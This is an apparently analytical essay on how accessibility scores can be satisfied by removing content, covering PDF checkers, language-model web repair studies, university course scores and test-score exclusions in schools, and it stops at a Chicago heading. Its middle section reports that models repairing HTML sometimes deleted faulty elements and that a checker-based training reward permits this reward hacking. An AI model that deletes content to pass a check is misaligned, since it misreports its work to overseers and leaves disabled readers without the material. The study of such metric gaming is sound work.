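Tests with planted faults don't show how well validators reflect the experience of reading ordinary PDFs. For *Uncovering the New Accessibility Crisis in Scholarly PDFs*, Kumar and Wang (2024) ran Acrobat's checker on 19,997 research papers and looked at six of its checks. About 75% of the papers failed all six, and 3.2% passed them all.

Papers that passed the alt-text check often still lacked useful descriptions of their figures. The check passed 1,691 papers, and Kumar and Wang could extract the alt text from 1,536 of them. In 95% of these, the alt text was a word such as "Image", "Figure" or "Logo". Only five papers had alt text that described what the figures showed.

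Kumar and Wang also read 133 of the papers with NVDA and with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. They found that a checker could confirm that a file had tags, table headers and a tab order, but not that the tags suited the content, that the headers belonged to the right cells or that the order made sense. A table tagged as ordinary paragraphs could even pass the check on table headers. The pass is vacuous because the tag structure contains no table, and a blind reader gets a run of figures without rows or columns. Removing every tag would be a less effective way to pass, because Acrobat's checker tends to fail a file on the table and alt-text checks when its objects have no tags.

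Some of these findings seem to conflict with Jain's. PAC detected every heading fault Jain planted, but Kumar and Wang found that the older PAC 3 passed 75% of the papers whose headings were badly nested. The software may have improved. The faults also differed. Jain broke one heading in an otherwise well-tagged file, while real papers often have headings without heading tags, and a validator can't find a skipped level among headings it doesn't recognise. Kumar and Wang took these rates from a small sample with extra compliant papers, and they warn against applying them to the whole collection.

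For *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation*, Kumar, Padath and Wang (2025) made controlled changes to 35 papers to produce 125 test files. They labelled each file as passing a criterion, failing it, containing nothing it applied to, or giving too little information to judge. An accessibility specialist then checked the labels, partly by listening to the files with VoiceOver. The researchers ran five checkers on 35 of the test files, and most gave a pass or a fail for tables and figures even where a file had none. The checkers also wrongly failed some files. PAC 2024, for instance, failed well-tagged files because decorative table borders had no tags, which the guidelines allow.

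A separate "not present" label would at least stop a missing table from counting as a good one. However, like the column in Conway's reports, it would not show whether the author had removed a table.

Schmitt-Koopmann and colleagues used a measure that does penalise missing tags. For each of 13 criteria, an expert goes through the tag structure by hand and calculates:

Score = 100 × (correct tags) / (correct tags + wrong tags)

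The count of wrong tags includes elements that should have a tag but don't. Suppose a page has ten elements, nine with correct tags and one with a wrong tag. The score is 90%. Removing the wrong tag leaves the score at 90%, because the element is still on the page and counts as an error, while correcting the tag raises it to 100%. If the score covered only tagged elements, either change would raise it to 100%. The measure takes its list of elements from the visible page, so it doesn't detect content deleted from the page itself. If the author deletes the tenth element from both the tags and the page, the score rises to nine out of nine, or 100%.

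## Language models that repair web pages to satisfy a checker

Researchers now use language models to repair accessibility problems by rewriting a page's HTML. In most of these systems, an automated checker first lists the page's violations, with the rule, the affected element and usually a severity for each. The model receives this list along with the code and returns a new version. The checker then runs again, and the repair counts as a success if there are fewer violations than before. Some systems send any remaining violations back to the model for another attempt.

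When the checker runs again after the model's edits, it tests only the new code and doesn't compare it with the old version. An element disappears from the list of violations whether the model fixed it or removed it, so deletion counts as success.

### Two repairs with no violations

Suppose a page contains these two lines and has no violations anywhere else:

```html
<h2>Third-quarter revenue</h2>
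<img src="chart-q3-revenue.png">
```

Deque's axe-core reports one critical violation, because the image has no alt text. One repair describes the chart:

```html
<h2>Third-quarter revenue</h2>
<img src="chart-q3-revenue.png"
     alt="Monthly revenue: July £2.1m, August £2.4m, September £3.0m">
```

The other removes it:

```html
<h2>Third-quarter revenue</h2>
```

Both versions have zero violations, but only the first gives a blind reader the figures. The second is a vacuous pass because it removes the figures for everyone and leaves a heading with nothing under it.

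Deleting the chart is also easier than describing it. A model that receives only the code has no access to the image, so it would have to invent the figures in the description, whereas deleting the image requires no information about what it shows.

### Three studies of repair

In *AccessGuru*, Fathallah, Hernández and Staab (2025) collected 3,500 violations from popular websites and built a system that sends them to a language model one at a time. The system scores each violation from 1 to 5 by severity, so the chart without alt text would score 5. If the model's new code scores zero, the system accepts it. Otherwise it asks the model once more, then keeps whichever version scores lowest, which may be the original.

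The researchers tested the system on 250 violations that software can detect. With OpenAI's GPT-4, it cleared 204 of them and reduced the average score by 84%. The best of three earlier prompting methods cleared 141 and reduced the score by 50%. Another 55 violations concerned meaning, such as an image whose alt text was just "image". Two people with accessibility experience judged those repairs and accepted 53.

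*LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Kimi K2.5 on repairing 308 files from the same collection. With one attempt per file, the average number of violations fell from 3.98 to 1.68. About 80% of the files improved, but only 26% ended with no violations. Allowing up to three attempts cost 52% more and gave almost the same results.

In *A11YRepair*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repaired the source code of whole web projects instead of single pages or fragments. They gathered 60 projects from GitHub, in which IBM's accessibility checker found 8,886 violations. Their system groups violations that share a cause so that the model can fix them together. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, it reduced the number of violations by 76.8%, compared with 60.1% for an earlier repair system that handled them one at a time.

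All three headline results rest mainly on a checker's output, but each study also looked at something else:

| Study | Text | Elements | Function | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathallah and colleagues | Not measured | Reviewed by hand for missing elements | Not measured | Noted during inspection, not scored |
| Oyelayo and colleagues | Not measured | Compared the page's structure before and after | Not measured | Not measured |
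| Huang and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Checked for new browser errors; audited ten projects by hand | Audited the same ten projects by hand |

### What survived of the page

The clearest evidence of deletion comes from Fathallah and colleagues, who read the models' responses. They found that all three earlier methods sometimes "removed rather than properly corrected" the faulty elements. This happened often with long pieces of code, where a model given sixteen elements to correct might return nine.

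They did not count these cases, so nobody knows how common the deletions were. It is also unclear whether the models removed elements because those elements were faulty, since a model may also drop elements when it cuts a long answer short. The earlier methods had not trained the models to lower the score, so they did not reward deletion. A checker would report fewer violations whatever the reason for the deletion.

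The researchers did not see deletion in their own system's results. They credit its prompt, which tells the model to put the complete corrected code between two markers. They also marked a response as not fixed if required elements were missing, which should have kept many deletions from improving the published results. But they added this review for the experiment. The loop itself accepts any code that scores zero, so anyone who ran it without the review would have only the prompt to prevent deletion.

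The checker can also miss smaller losses. In the study's worked example, the model correctly names a subscribe button but changes its class, a label that style sheets and scripts use to find it, from "subscribe-button" to "subscribe". Any styling or script that depended on the old class would stop working, and the checker would not report the problem.

Oyelayo and colleagues tested for this sort of damage by comparing the tree of elements before and after each repair. After a single repair attempt, the structure stayed largely intact in 68.2% of files, while the number of violations fell in 80.2%. At least 12% of the files, or about 37, must therefore have had fewer violations but a substantially different structure. A system that only counted violations would have recorded all of them as improvements.

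The 37 files didn't necessarily lose content, because a proper repair can also change a page's structure. The most common violation in the study was text outside any landmark, a labelled region that screen reader users can jump to, and the proper repair is to wrap that text in a new element. The comparison can also miss a real loss, because the researchers treat a similarity of 0.85 or more as high. Removing one chart from a page of several hundred elements would probably leave the similarity well above that.

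This test couldn't show whether a repaired page still worked, because the researchers removed scripts and style sheets before giving the page to the model. They don't mention restoring these in their description of the method. If the checker ran on the stripped version, some contrast violations would have disappeared with the styles that caused them, whatever the model did.

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing whether the repaired pages still worked. Their system rebuilds the project after each change and rejects the change if the page fails to display correctly or produces new errors in the browser. This check would catch a broken script but not a missing chart, because a page still displays correctly without one.

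They also inspected the repairs to ten projects by hand, after three rounds with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to see whether each fix made sense and kept the page's function and layout. They found that 88.6% of genuine violations had been resolved, close to the checker's figure of 87.5%. They also found six regressions that the checker had missed, none of which involved deleted content. Five were contrast repairs that made the colours of a control's different states harder to tell apart, such as when a user points at it, and one changed the spacing.

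This is the best evidence in the three studies that a high repair rate need not come from deletion. Project maintainers also merged 61 of the system's patches. Their approval is a further check because maintainers normally review a patch as a list of added and removed lines, where a deleted chart is easy to see.

Repairs can look much worse when judged by functional tests than by violation counts. In *A11y-Bench*, Tschoner (2025) judged repairs to 51 real accessibility bugs by running each project's own tests. Three openly available models fully resolved only one bug between them. The models and tasks differ too much from those in the other studies for a direct comparison. A project's tests can also miss a deletion if none covers the deleted part, a familiar problem in program repair.

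### New faults from the repairs

Repairs can also add violations. Oyelayo and colleagues give examples from three pages of the technology news site Ars Technica. Each page had a container marked aria-hidden that still held links or buttons reachable by keyboard, so a blind person pressing Tab would land on a control that the screen reader doesn't announce. Other examples include duplicate identifiers and radio buttons that belonged to no group.

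The total number of violations on one of these pages rose from 17 to 24. On the other two, the count in each category did not change, so some of the faults that the study attributes to the model may already have been there.

The checker reports such controls, so they count against the repair. But another pass through the loop could clear the violation by also making the controls unreachable by keyboard, as on Matuzović's page.

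Huang and colleagues counted 679 new violations across their 60 projects, about one for every 13 original violations. The earlier system, which repaired violations one at a time, introduced 2,387. In one preliminary test, a model repairing violations one at a time gave some icons one name in one file and a different name in another. The spoken names no longer matched the visible labels, which causes trouble for people who operate a page by saying its labels aloud.

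The repair rate is a poor guide to this damage. On the ten-project subset, the system cleared 78.2% of violations with o4-mini and 80.6% with Kimi K2.5, but it introduced 172 new violations with o4-mini and 322 with Kimi K2.5. Newer models may well do better on both measures.

### Training a model on the checker's count

Prompting does not change the model, but training on a checker's results makes the model more likely to write the kind of code that scored well, even if it scored well for the wrong reason. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system, through training or search, earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

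Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *A11YN*, used axe-core's results as the reward for training a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They gave it 6,800 requests for web pages, such as a login screen with a dark theme. The model wrote six pages for each request, and each page earned:

Reward = 2.0 − (0.1 × minor + 0.2 × moderate + 0.3 × serious + 0.4 × critical)

Each term counts the elements with violations of that severity, and the reward cannot fall below zero. Training then made the model more likely to write pages like those that scored above the average for their group of six.

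The reward does not measure content. Describing the revenue chart would raise the reward from 1.6 to 2.0, and so would deleting it. If one of the six pages is shorter than the rest, it may score higher only because it has fewer places for a violation to occur. A page with just a title, a declared language and one heading inside a main landmark would probably earn the full 2.0. Based on the published totals, an average test page would lose about 1.8 points before training and about 0.6 after it.

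The training discouraged extreme shortcuts by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. But that penalty had a small weight and did not measure whether a page contained what the user had asked for.

On 300 new requests based on real web pages, training reduced the severity-weighted total of violations by 64%, from 5,392 to 1,918. The total per element fell from 0.38 to 0.15. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated the pages for appearance and relevance, and their average rating was 3.6 out of 5 both before and after training. This is evidence against wholesale deletion, since nearly blank pages would presumably have scored badly. But an average rating of whole pages could miss the loss of a few items from each.

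Dividing the published weighted total by the rate per element gives a rough estimate of page size, about 47 elements before training and 43 after, a fall of roughly a tenth. Because the rates are rounded, the true fall could be from about 5% to 14%. Yoon and colleagues do not report this fall, and it doesn't prove that content was lost, because tidier code can show the same content with fewer elements. When the model revised its pages using violation reports, without the training, the same calculation gives about 57 elements per page.

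Some of the improvement cannot have come from deletion. The number of pages with a missing or duplicated main landmark fell from 164 to 17, and a page without a main landmark can pass only by adding one. Links without a readable name fell from 129 to 47. The researchers credit better link text, but writing fewer links would also lower that number.

This reward therefore allows the deletion shortcut, but the study does not show that the model learned it. The test requests specify the components each page should have, so one could check directly by counting how many of them appear before and after training.

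A better judge of quality could make the reward harder to satisfy with useless content. Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026) tested language models as judges of whether accessibility features make sense, and suggest using such judges as a source of reward in training. The judges detected 80–92% of planted faults. Such a judge might reject "image" as a description of the revenue chart, but it would also need the user's request or the original code to detect that the chart was missing.

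## University course scores and the removal of teaching material

A program that repairs a web page from its code alone cannot determine whether a missing chart mattered. University teachers know what their files are for, but many must now reach a compliance score, and deleting files is often the quickest way to raise it. Their universities frequently recommend deleting files, mostly for good reasons.

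### From file scores to a course score

Many universities run their courses on Canvas, an online platform where teachers post readings, slides, quizzes and announcements. Teachers usually copy a course from one term to the next, so old files pile up. Two add-on checkers, Ally and UDOIT, scan this material and give each course a percentage score.

According to Anthology's help page *Accessibility Scores*, its Ally tool checks PDFs, Word and PowerPoint files, images and pages written in the course editor, and scores each one by how severe its faults are. It labels scores up to 33% "Low" and a score of 100% "Perfect". The course score is the average across all files and content, as LSU Shreveport's *Viewing Your Course Accessibility Report* explains. Deleting a poor file can therefore raise the course score as much as repairing one. Deletion can also raise the score for the whole institution.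 Anthology's *Institution report overview* describes a term score that averages every item in that term's courses and leaves out deleted courses.

UDOIT uses a more elaborate formula. It groups faults into types, such as link faults, and sorts the types into high, medium and low impact, according to *How Does Scoring Work* by Cidi Labs, which sells the version discussed here. Each impact category gets a percentage, and the course score is a weighted combination of the three. Universities can change the weights and move fault types between categories. In December 2025, for example, Harvard Graduate School of Education announced in *New UDOIT Accessibility Scoring System* (2025) that faults in page structure and headings would count as high impact instead of medium. The school also gave high importance to any media embedded from a platform other than Panopto, its preferred video service, so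 a well-captioned video hosted elsewhere may count against a course.

None of these formulas measures how much a file matters to the teaching. D2L, which makes a rival course platform, explains in *Understand accessibility scores and weighting* that its checker gives every item the same baseline weight. A set text therefore counts as much as an optional handout.

Universities also differ in whether they score unpublished items, which the teacher has hidden from students, and unused items, which no page or module in the course links to. Ally counts both, according to the University of Washington's *Working on Accessibility in Your Course*. UDOIT also counts both by default, but administrators can exclude either kind, according to Cidi Labs' *How does toggling the "Score Unused Content" and "Score Unpublished Content" settings*. The University of Wisconsin-Superior counts unpublished items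 but not unused ones, according to its *How to View and Interpret Your UDOIT Course Accessibility Score*. *Tech Tip Tuesday #87*, from Virginia's community colleges (VCCS), tells staff that UDOIT by default scans only published content that is in use. That contradicts Cidi Labs' page, perhaps because the colleges mistook their own setting for the default.

The setting determines what a teacher has to do to stop a faulty reading from lowering the score without repairing it:

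| Tool and setting | What counts | Least a teacher must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | Everything in the course | Delete the file |
| UDOIT, maker's default | Everything in the course | Delete the file |
| UDOIT at UW-Superior | Items in use, published or not | Remove every link to the file |
| UDOIT as VCCS describes it | Published items in use | Unpublish the file |

Excluding unused files from the score gives teachers less reason to delete clutter, but it makes it easier to hide a needed file. UW-Superior lists three ways to stop an item from affecting the score, in this order: remove it from the course, remove it from all modules and links, or fix its faults.

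Most of the people who see a course's accessibility score are not the people who would notice that a reading had been removed. Students do not normally see the scores, and Emerson College tells its staff that students cannot see Ally's course report. Managers often see the scores of many courses. College for Creative Studies' *View All Canvas Course Accessibility Scores for a Subaccount* shows department chairs how to find the mean score for their courses, which is 66% in its example. According to California State University San Marcos's *Instructional Materials*, a specialist reviews the scores of all courses every semester and offers a badge to those that reach 85%.

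### Advice to delete

Deans at Johnson County Community College, in Kansas, wanted every course planned for spring 2026 to score at least 90% in Ally by December 2025. The college's *Quick Wins for Accessibility* lists five steps towards this target. The first is removing unused files, such as old syllabuses and slides, which "can significantly boost your score". The second is making repairs, such as adding alt text and table headers.

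Other universities give similar advice. CSUSM warns that unused files have "a negative effect on the accessibility score" and strongly encourages teachers to delete them after saving a copy elsewhere. Texas A&M's *What is Tidy Up* lists "improving accessibility score by deleting not needed materials" among the things its deletion tool can do, and Florida State has a guide called "Clean Up Your Ally Score with TidyUP".

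TidyUP, a Canvas tool from Cidi Labs, scans a course and lists the files that nothing links to. Indiana University's *Improve Your Accessibility Score Using TidyUP* (2025) explains that the tool puts a red bin icon beside each unused file. Files in use have no icon, and teachers cannot delete them through the tool. Teachers can download copies of the unused files before deleting them, and may also find those files in earlier versions of the course.

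Most of this advice is sound. Teachers who delete superseded files have fewer to repair. At San Marcos, the specialist who repairs materials for disabled students also spends time on files that no one will open. Cidi Labs' *Declutter Canvas, Propel Progress* (2026) advises, "Don't spend time remediating content students will never see." The company sells the tool, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Forgotten files also make the score a worse measure of what current students can use, so removing them can make it more accurate as well as higher.

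Deleting leftover files can raise a course's score without affecting students, but the score may still fall short of the target. Suppose a course has 60 files in use that average 82 and 40 leftover files that average 45. Its score is about 67, and deleting the leftovers raises it to 82. A teacher who has to reach 90 is still eight points short, and any further deletions would remove files that students use.

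### Where tidying can cost students something

TidyUP may list an image from an exam question as unused because it cannot scan question banks, the stores of questions from which Canvas builds quizzes. The University of Washington suggests putting all such images on an unpublished page so that TidyUP treats them as in use. Without this step, a teacher could delete a diagram and find out only when students take the quiz.

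A missing link also doesn't prove that students never open a file. Indiana University mentions that students can find old files in a course. If they can find an old timetable, they can presumably also find a supplementary reading that the teacher uploaded but never linked, and TidyUP would list both.

Some advice is worded more loosely than the tool's own test. Emerson College tells teachers to delete items they "don't need" because these might be "dragging down" the score. Students may still need an item that the teacher doesn't, and the mention of the score gives the teacher a reason to delete it. As a temporary fix for images with poor contrast, Emerson also suggests adjusting the contrast, or cropping out or covering the part that causes the problem. Covering an empty corner does no harm, but covering a chart's faint axis labels would hide them from everyone, including the students who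 could read them before.

The *Canvas Accessibility Training Series 2025* (2025), from UIW, a private university in Texas, also makes deletion its first "quick win". But it warns that "a perfect Ally score does not equal compliance". Its example is that Ally flags videos without captions but does not lower the score for them. A course could therefore score 100% with lectures that deaf students can't follow. The guide tells teachers to judge whether an image is decorative by considering whether students would lose information they need if it were removed, a test that would work just as well for files.

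When the University of Minnesota tested its instructions for removing course content, the instructors who took part asked why they should delete material and how to decide what to save. University of Minnesota's *Canvas* reports that the project team then revised the instructions. One instructor's rule was to delete "stuff you keep copying over but haven't used", which is safer than choosing what to delete by its effect on the score. University of Minnesota Duluth recommends that teachers who are nervous about deleting anything move files to a separate development site, which it says neither the federal rule nor the scans cover. That protects the teacher's copy, but students still lose any file the course was using.

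### The Title II rule and its extension

Much of the pressure to reach these scores comes from a federal rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which prohibits state and local public bodies, including public universities, from discriminating against disabled people. The Department of Justice issued the rule in April 2024, making WCAG 2.1 level AA the technical standard for these bodies' websites and mobile apps. Bodies serving at least 50,000 people had until April 24, 2026 to comply, and smaller ones had another year.

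The rule addresses a real problem. *These blind students say their college blocked their education* (Mehta, 2026) reports on Miranda Lacy and Harold Rogers, two blind students on an online social work course at West Virginia University. When Rogers opened a PDF from one of his classes, his screen reader repeated "misspell" at a gap in the title and announced a chart only as an unlabelled image. If his lecturer had deleted the file, the course score would probably have gone up, but Rogers would have had no reading at all.

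A university can also keep some old material without repairing it. Mondaq's *Digital Accessibility*, a legal briefing, lists exceptions for archived web content, certain documents and social media posts that predate the deadline, and content from unaffiliated third parties. Its examples include retired course sites and digitised archival collections. But the exceptions are narrow and offer little help with a chapter on this term's reading list. The Department's 2023 proposal included exceptions for some course content, but the Department dropped them from the final rule after public comment.

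Ohio State's *Faculty Guidance* (2025) told teachers that the rule "does not require removing content". It advised them to keep teaching and posting materials, start with large or frequently repeated courses, and record barriers along with a plan for fixing them. For material they could not yet make accessible, they should explain in the syllabus how to request an alternative. Under this approach, a department has to show what it has fixed and what it plans to fix, so it gains nothing by deleting a needed reading.

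Ohio State is right about removal, but it overstates the rule's leniency when it says the law calls for "documented progress" and not "instant perfection". The rule requires public bodies to meet a standard by a set date, and excuses them only from changes that would fundamentally alter a service or impose an undue burden.

On April 20, 2026, four days before the first deadline, the Department of Justice postponed both dates by a year. Its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives larger bodies until April 26, 2027 and smaller ones until April 26, 2028. The Department said that it had overestimated the staff and technology available to these bodies, and that they would face lawsuits without the extension. It also concluded that generative AI cannot yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale.

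Associations representing schools had asked for more time or a lower standard. One warned that the original dates could push districts into "rapid, procedural box-checking" instead of thoughtful work. That association had an interest in delay and did not mention deletion, but removing files to reach a percentage by December would fit its description. More time makes repair easier, but deletion still affects a course score in the same way.

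Disability organisations opposed any delay. A group of accessibility organisations argued that it would penalise universities that had already done the work and deny disabled students full participation. The National Federation of the Blind pointed out that the rule had already had 14 years of consideration and compromise. The Department of Justice replied that the delay would eventually lead to better compliance, but acknowledged that some disabled people would have to request accessible documents and wait for them.

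### The Berkeley recordings

The best-documented removal of teaching material followed from the ADA's general duty not to discriminate, which is much older than the 2024 rule. Between 2006 and 2015, the University of California, Berkeley, put recordings of its lectures online for anyone to use, according to *Publicly Accessible Online Content May Require Closed Captioning*, a briefing by the law firm AALRR. Berkeley's figures for December 2015 add up to about 43,000 hours of video and audio on YouTube and Apple's iTunes U, or roughly 33,000 if videos on both are counted once.

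The National Association of the Deaf complained to the Department of Justice that deaf people could not use this material. Stacy Nowak, a deaf professor at Gallaudet University in Washington, wanted to use a Berkeley journalism course in her own teaching. Glenn Lockhart, who is also deaf and worked at Gallaudet, had tried to take communications courses from Berkeley but was unable to.

The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Findings and Conclusions Based on its Investigation* (2016) upheld the complaint. Investigators examined 26 of Berkeley's free online courses, 30 YouTube lectures and 99 lectures on iTunes U. None of the first 16 courses they reviewed was fully accessible. Of 543 YouTube videos they could identify, 75 had captions written by people, and many others had automatic captions that the investigators found inaccurate and incomplete. None of the iTunes U videos they reviewed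 had captions. Blind people also faced barriers. One professor pointed at an image and discussed its structure without describing it, and many course PDFs had missing or incorrect tags.

The letter required Berkeley to monitor its compliance, develop procedures to make its courses and recordings meet WCAG 2.0 at level AA, invite feedback from users, and pay damages to the people it had harmed. It threatened a lawsuit if the two sides could not agree. The letter contained no request to withdraw material, but withdrawing the recordings would satisfy the demand for conforming content as a vacuous pass, because no recordings would be left to fail.

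In early March 2017 Berkeley announced that it would restrict access to more than 20,000 recordings. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley to Restrict Access to Course Capture Videos, Audio Lectures* (2017) reported that from March 15 the university would suspend the iTunes U material and move the YouTube lectures to a channel that required a campus login. After that, only people with a login could access the recordings.

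Berkeley removed public access partly because of cost. According to cielo24's *UC Berkeley’s Public Online Content is Found to Violate Federal Law*, Cathy Koshland, the vice chancellor for undergraduate education, had responded to the federal letter by warning that captioning and other work would be extremely expensive and that the university might have to remove public access. Berkeley also presented the removal as part of its effort to improve accessibility, with new, accessible material replacing recordings that were three to ten years old. Koshland added that the removal would "partially address" the federal findings.

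Berkeley had tens of thousands of hours to caption, so its concern about cost is easy to believe, although the Department of Justice found that it had not shown the work to be an undue burden. In May 2015, more than a year before those findings, the university told investigators that it would limit new recordings to enrolled students for "budget reasons". Money therefore mattered before any federal demand, but the complaint was already under investigation, so it is hard to separate cost from the complaint as a motive.

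Critics disagreed about who was to blame, and captioning companies blamed the university. 3Play Media's *UC Berkeley Revoking Public Access to Educational Media, Cites Captioning Expenses* argued that Berkeley had in effect limited its legal obligations to people on campus, and cielo24 pointed out that the obligations dated from 1990. Both companies sell captions, so they had a commercial interest in Berkeley captioning the material instead of removing it.

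The Washington Times (2017) put more of the responsibility on the complainants and the federal government. It reported an "ultimatum" from officials to fix the videos or make them available only to students. That choice does not appear in the letter of findings, but the letter did combine an expensive demand with the threat of a lawsuit, which probably made withdrawal more attractive. Nowak and Lockhart did not get the lectures they could follow that they had asked for, and hearing members of the public lost access to the existing ones.

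The dispute led to a settlement more than five years later, in late November 2022, when the Department filed a complaint together with a proposed consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. Campus Technology's *DOJ Agreement with UC Berkeley Over Digital Content Accessibility* (2022) quotes Assistant Attorney General Kristen Clarke as saying the decree will give disabled people access to Berkeley's "numerous free online courses, conferences, lectures, performances and other programming". Withdrawing the recordings would not provide that access, because the material has to be both online and accessible.

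### Reports of removal in 2025 and 2026

Evidence that universities removed needed material before the 2026 deadline is much weaker. The closest thing to a report is UCLA Faculty Association's *Coming April 24th* (2026), a blog post that quotes the news site EdSource, which in turn summarises a story in Berkeley's student newspaper. The post gives only a third-hand account of some Berkeley teachers' fear that public materials might now disappear. It also says that removal "happened after the 2022 lawsuit", which may be a mistaken reference to the 2017 withdrawal.

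Some universities planned for removal. UC San Diego scanned more than 2,500 public websites and web addresses, and classed the 56% that scored 90 or more as compliant. Its slides, *Digital Accessibility Overview and Strategy* (2026), also refer to a "take-down process". That process could remove abandoned sites or useful ones, so its existence doesn't show that anyone lost something they needed.

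Nobody appears to have published a survey or count of the needed course material removed in these two years. The guidance shows that universities told teachers to delete files, and that many linked this advice to the score, but it doesn't show what teachers deleted. The lack of reports is not strong evidence that little was lost, because new students would not know that last year's class had an extra reading. Universities could find out by comparing the file lists of this year's courses with those of earlier versions, many of which are still on Canvas, and asking teachers about the missing files.

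### Replacing PDFs with web pages

When students still need a file, converting a faulty PDF to another format is better than deleting it. UMass Dartmouth has told its teachers to stop publishing course materials as PDFs on Canvas or any university website. In *Faculty Compliance with Course Accessibility Requirements*, the university also offers librarians' help in finding accessible versions of articles and chapters that courses now use as scans. Without such help, teachers could easily respond to a ban on PDFs by deleting the readings.

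The replacement is often a web page. UDOIT can turn a PDF into a Canvas page, and the University of Illinois Chicago has launched an AI service that converts inaccessible PDFs into Markdown, a simple text format that marks headings and lists and converts easily into a web page. UIC's *ADA Title II deadline extended, digital accessibility progress* describes the service as a beta version. A web page has no separate tag tree to repair, because the same code can display a heading and identify it to a screen reader. Johnson County Community College instead recommends replacing the PDF with the original Word or PowerPoint file, which is simpler and easier to correct than the PDF. Students who prefer a PDF can still download one through Ally.

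Converting a PDF keeps the reading available to students, though the course score may be no higher than if the teacher had deleted the file. Conversion can also lose content. Berkeley teachers complained that mathematical formulas do not convert easily into accessible formats, and tables and charts can have the same problem. If the software drops an equation, the checker has one fewer element to test, and the new page may well score 100. Someone who knows the subject therefore needs to compare the new page with the PDF before deleting the original.

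## Schools that raised test results by leaving pupils out

In this case people, not software, removed pupils from the score. The case matters because economists have measured how much this happened, which nobody seems to have done for deleted course files.

During the 1990s many American states began to rate schools by their pupils' results on standardized tests, with rewards and penalties attached. The rules usually excluded some pupils' results, because a test in English is a poor measure of what a child who has just arrived speaking only Spanish has learned, and a school shouldn't get a bad rating for taking many severely disabled children. But a school that can decide which pupils fall into these groups can choose whose results count. Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, describe an unavoidable trade-off between a rating system that makes fair allowance for different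 pupils and one that schools can't manipulate.

### What a pass rate rewards

States mostly rated schools by a pass rate:

Pass rate = pupils who pass / pupils whose results count

Suppose 60 of a school's 100 pupils would pass a test. If the school teaches one more pupil well enough to pass, the pass rate rises to 61%. If it instead leaves one pupil who would have failed out of the test, the rate rises to 60.6% (60 of 99) without that pupil learning anything more.

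If P of N pupils pass, teaching one more to pass raises the pass rate by 1/N, and leaving out one who would fail raises it by P / (N(N − 1)). The second gain is the first multiplied by P / (N − 1), which is roughly the pass rate. Leaving out a pupil who would fail therefore raises the rate about 60% as much as teaching that pupil to pass in a school where 60% pass, and about 90% as much where 90% pass.

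Texas sorted its schools into four ratings, from "low-performing" to "exemplary", and a school moved up only when its pass rate reached a set level. Cullen and Reback give the example of a school that expects 68% of its pupils to pass when the next rating requires 70%. Leaving out three of every hundred pupils, all likely to fail, would be enough, since 68 / 97 is 70.1%. A school at 40% would have to leave out far too many pupils to reach 70%, and one at 85% is already above it. If schools exclude pupils to raise their rating, the exclusions should cluster in schools near a threshold and among pupils likely to fail, and economists have looked for them there.

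### Disability labels in Florida

American schools provide special education, meaning extra help or an adapted curriculum, to pupils with disabilities. When Florida introduced a new state test in the 1996–97 school year, it did not count the scores of pupils with most kinds of disability towards their school's results. Pupils with speech or language impairments were among the few exceptions.

Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, followed pupils up to eighth grade in six large Florida counties from 1991 to 1999. They compared each pupil's chance of having a disability label that exempted them from the test before and after the test was introduced. Their simplest estimate is that testing raised this chance by 5.6 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 8.9% over the whole period. That estimate doesn't account for the fact that labelling was already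 becoming more common. When they include a time trend, the estimated rise is about 1 point for better-off pupils and 4.9 points for those eligible for free school lunches, the usual sign of a low family income.

Even these estimates look large compared with the raw rates. The share of pupils with an exempt label averaged about 8% in the five years before the test and about 10% in the three years after it, so the estimates depend a good deal on the statistical model.

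The timing of the new labels is more persuasive than the size of the increase. Fourth grade was the first in which results counted, and of the early moves between grades, only the one from third to fourth saw new labels become more common. Among low-income pupils without a label in third grade, the share who had one a year later rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. For better-off pupils it stayed at 1.9%. Schools with many poor pupils, which had more reason to fear a bad rating, also relabelled pupils more often.

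None of this shows what anyone intended. Teachers preparing a class for its first important test may notice children who have needed help for years. That less easily explains a narrower comparison by Figlio and Getzler, which covered only pupils who had either a learning disability, which exempted them, or a disability that did not automatically do so. After the test was introduced, low scorers in this group became more likely to have the exempt label. However, few pupils switched between the two labels, and Figlio and Getzler treat the result as supporting evidence only.

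### Exemptions in Texas

Texas's rating rules let Cullen and Reback identify more exactly which pupils a school would benefit from leaving out. A school's rating depended on its overall pass rate and on the separate pass rates of its White, Hispanic, Black and economically disadvantaged pupils, provided each group was large enough, so one group's low pass rate could keep the whole school's rating down. Schools could leave out the results of pupils who were in special education, had limited English, were absent on the day of the test or had recently moved into the district.

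Cullen and Reback predicted each group's pass rate from the previous year's scores, then compared groups within the same school and year. When a group was likely to hold the school back from a higher rating, its exemption rate rose by 0.6 percentage points more than that of other groups. Allowing for each group's own trend in each school raised the estimate to 1.7 points. The same method gave estimates of 2.3 points for Hispanic pupils and 3.9 for Black pupils, but no similar effect for White pupils. Texas had set separate targets so that schools would improve teaching for every group, but administrators could also see from the targets which pupils' absence would help the school's rating most.

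In a second test, at the level of the whole school, Cullen and Reback simulated how much a school could improve its chance of a rating by exempting up to 3% more pupils, and whether that benefit had grown since the year before. Among schools aiming for the same rating as before, those whose benefit had grown were 3.4 percentage points more likely to increase exemptions, mostly through special education and absences. But the exemption rate rose by only 0.41 percentage points in these schools, and by no statistically detectable amount across the full sample. The increase was small compared with the quarter of pupils' results that, on average, already did not count. Cullen and Reback call the behaviour "moderate".

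This design handles innocent explanations better than the Florida design does, because a child's need for help shouldn't depend on how close their ethnic group is to a state threshold. The schools' motive still has to be inferred from the pattern. Texas schools also had a financial reason to label pupils, since special education brought in more state money. Cullen and Reback allowed for this incentive, which simple before-and-after comparisons leave out. Figlio and Getzler cite an earlier study by Cullen in which funding explained nearly 40% of the growth in Texas disability rates.

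### Special education in Chicago

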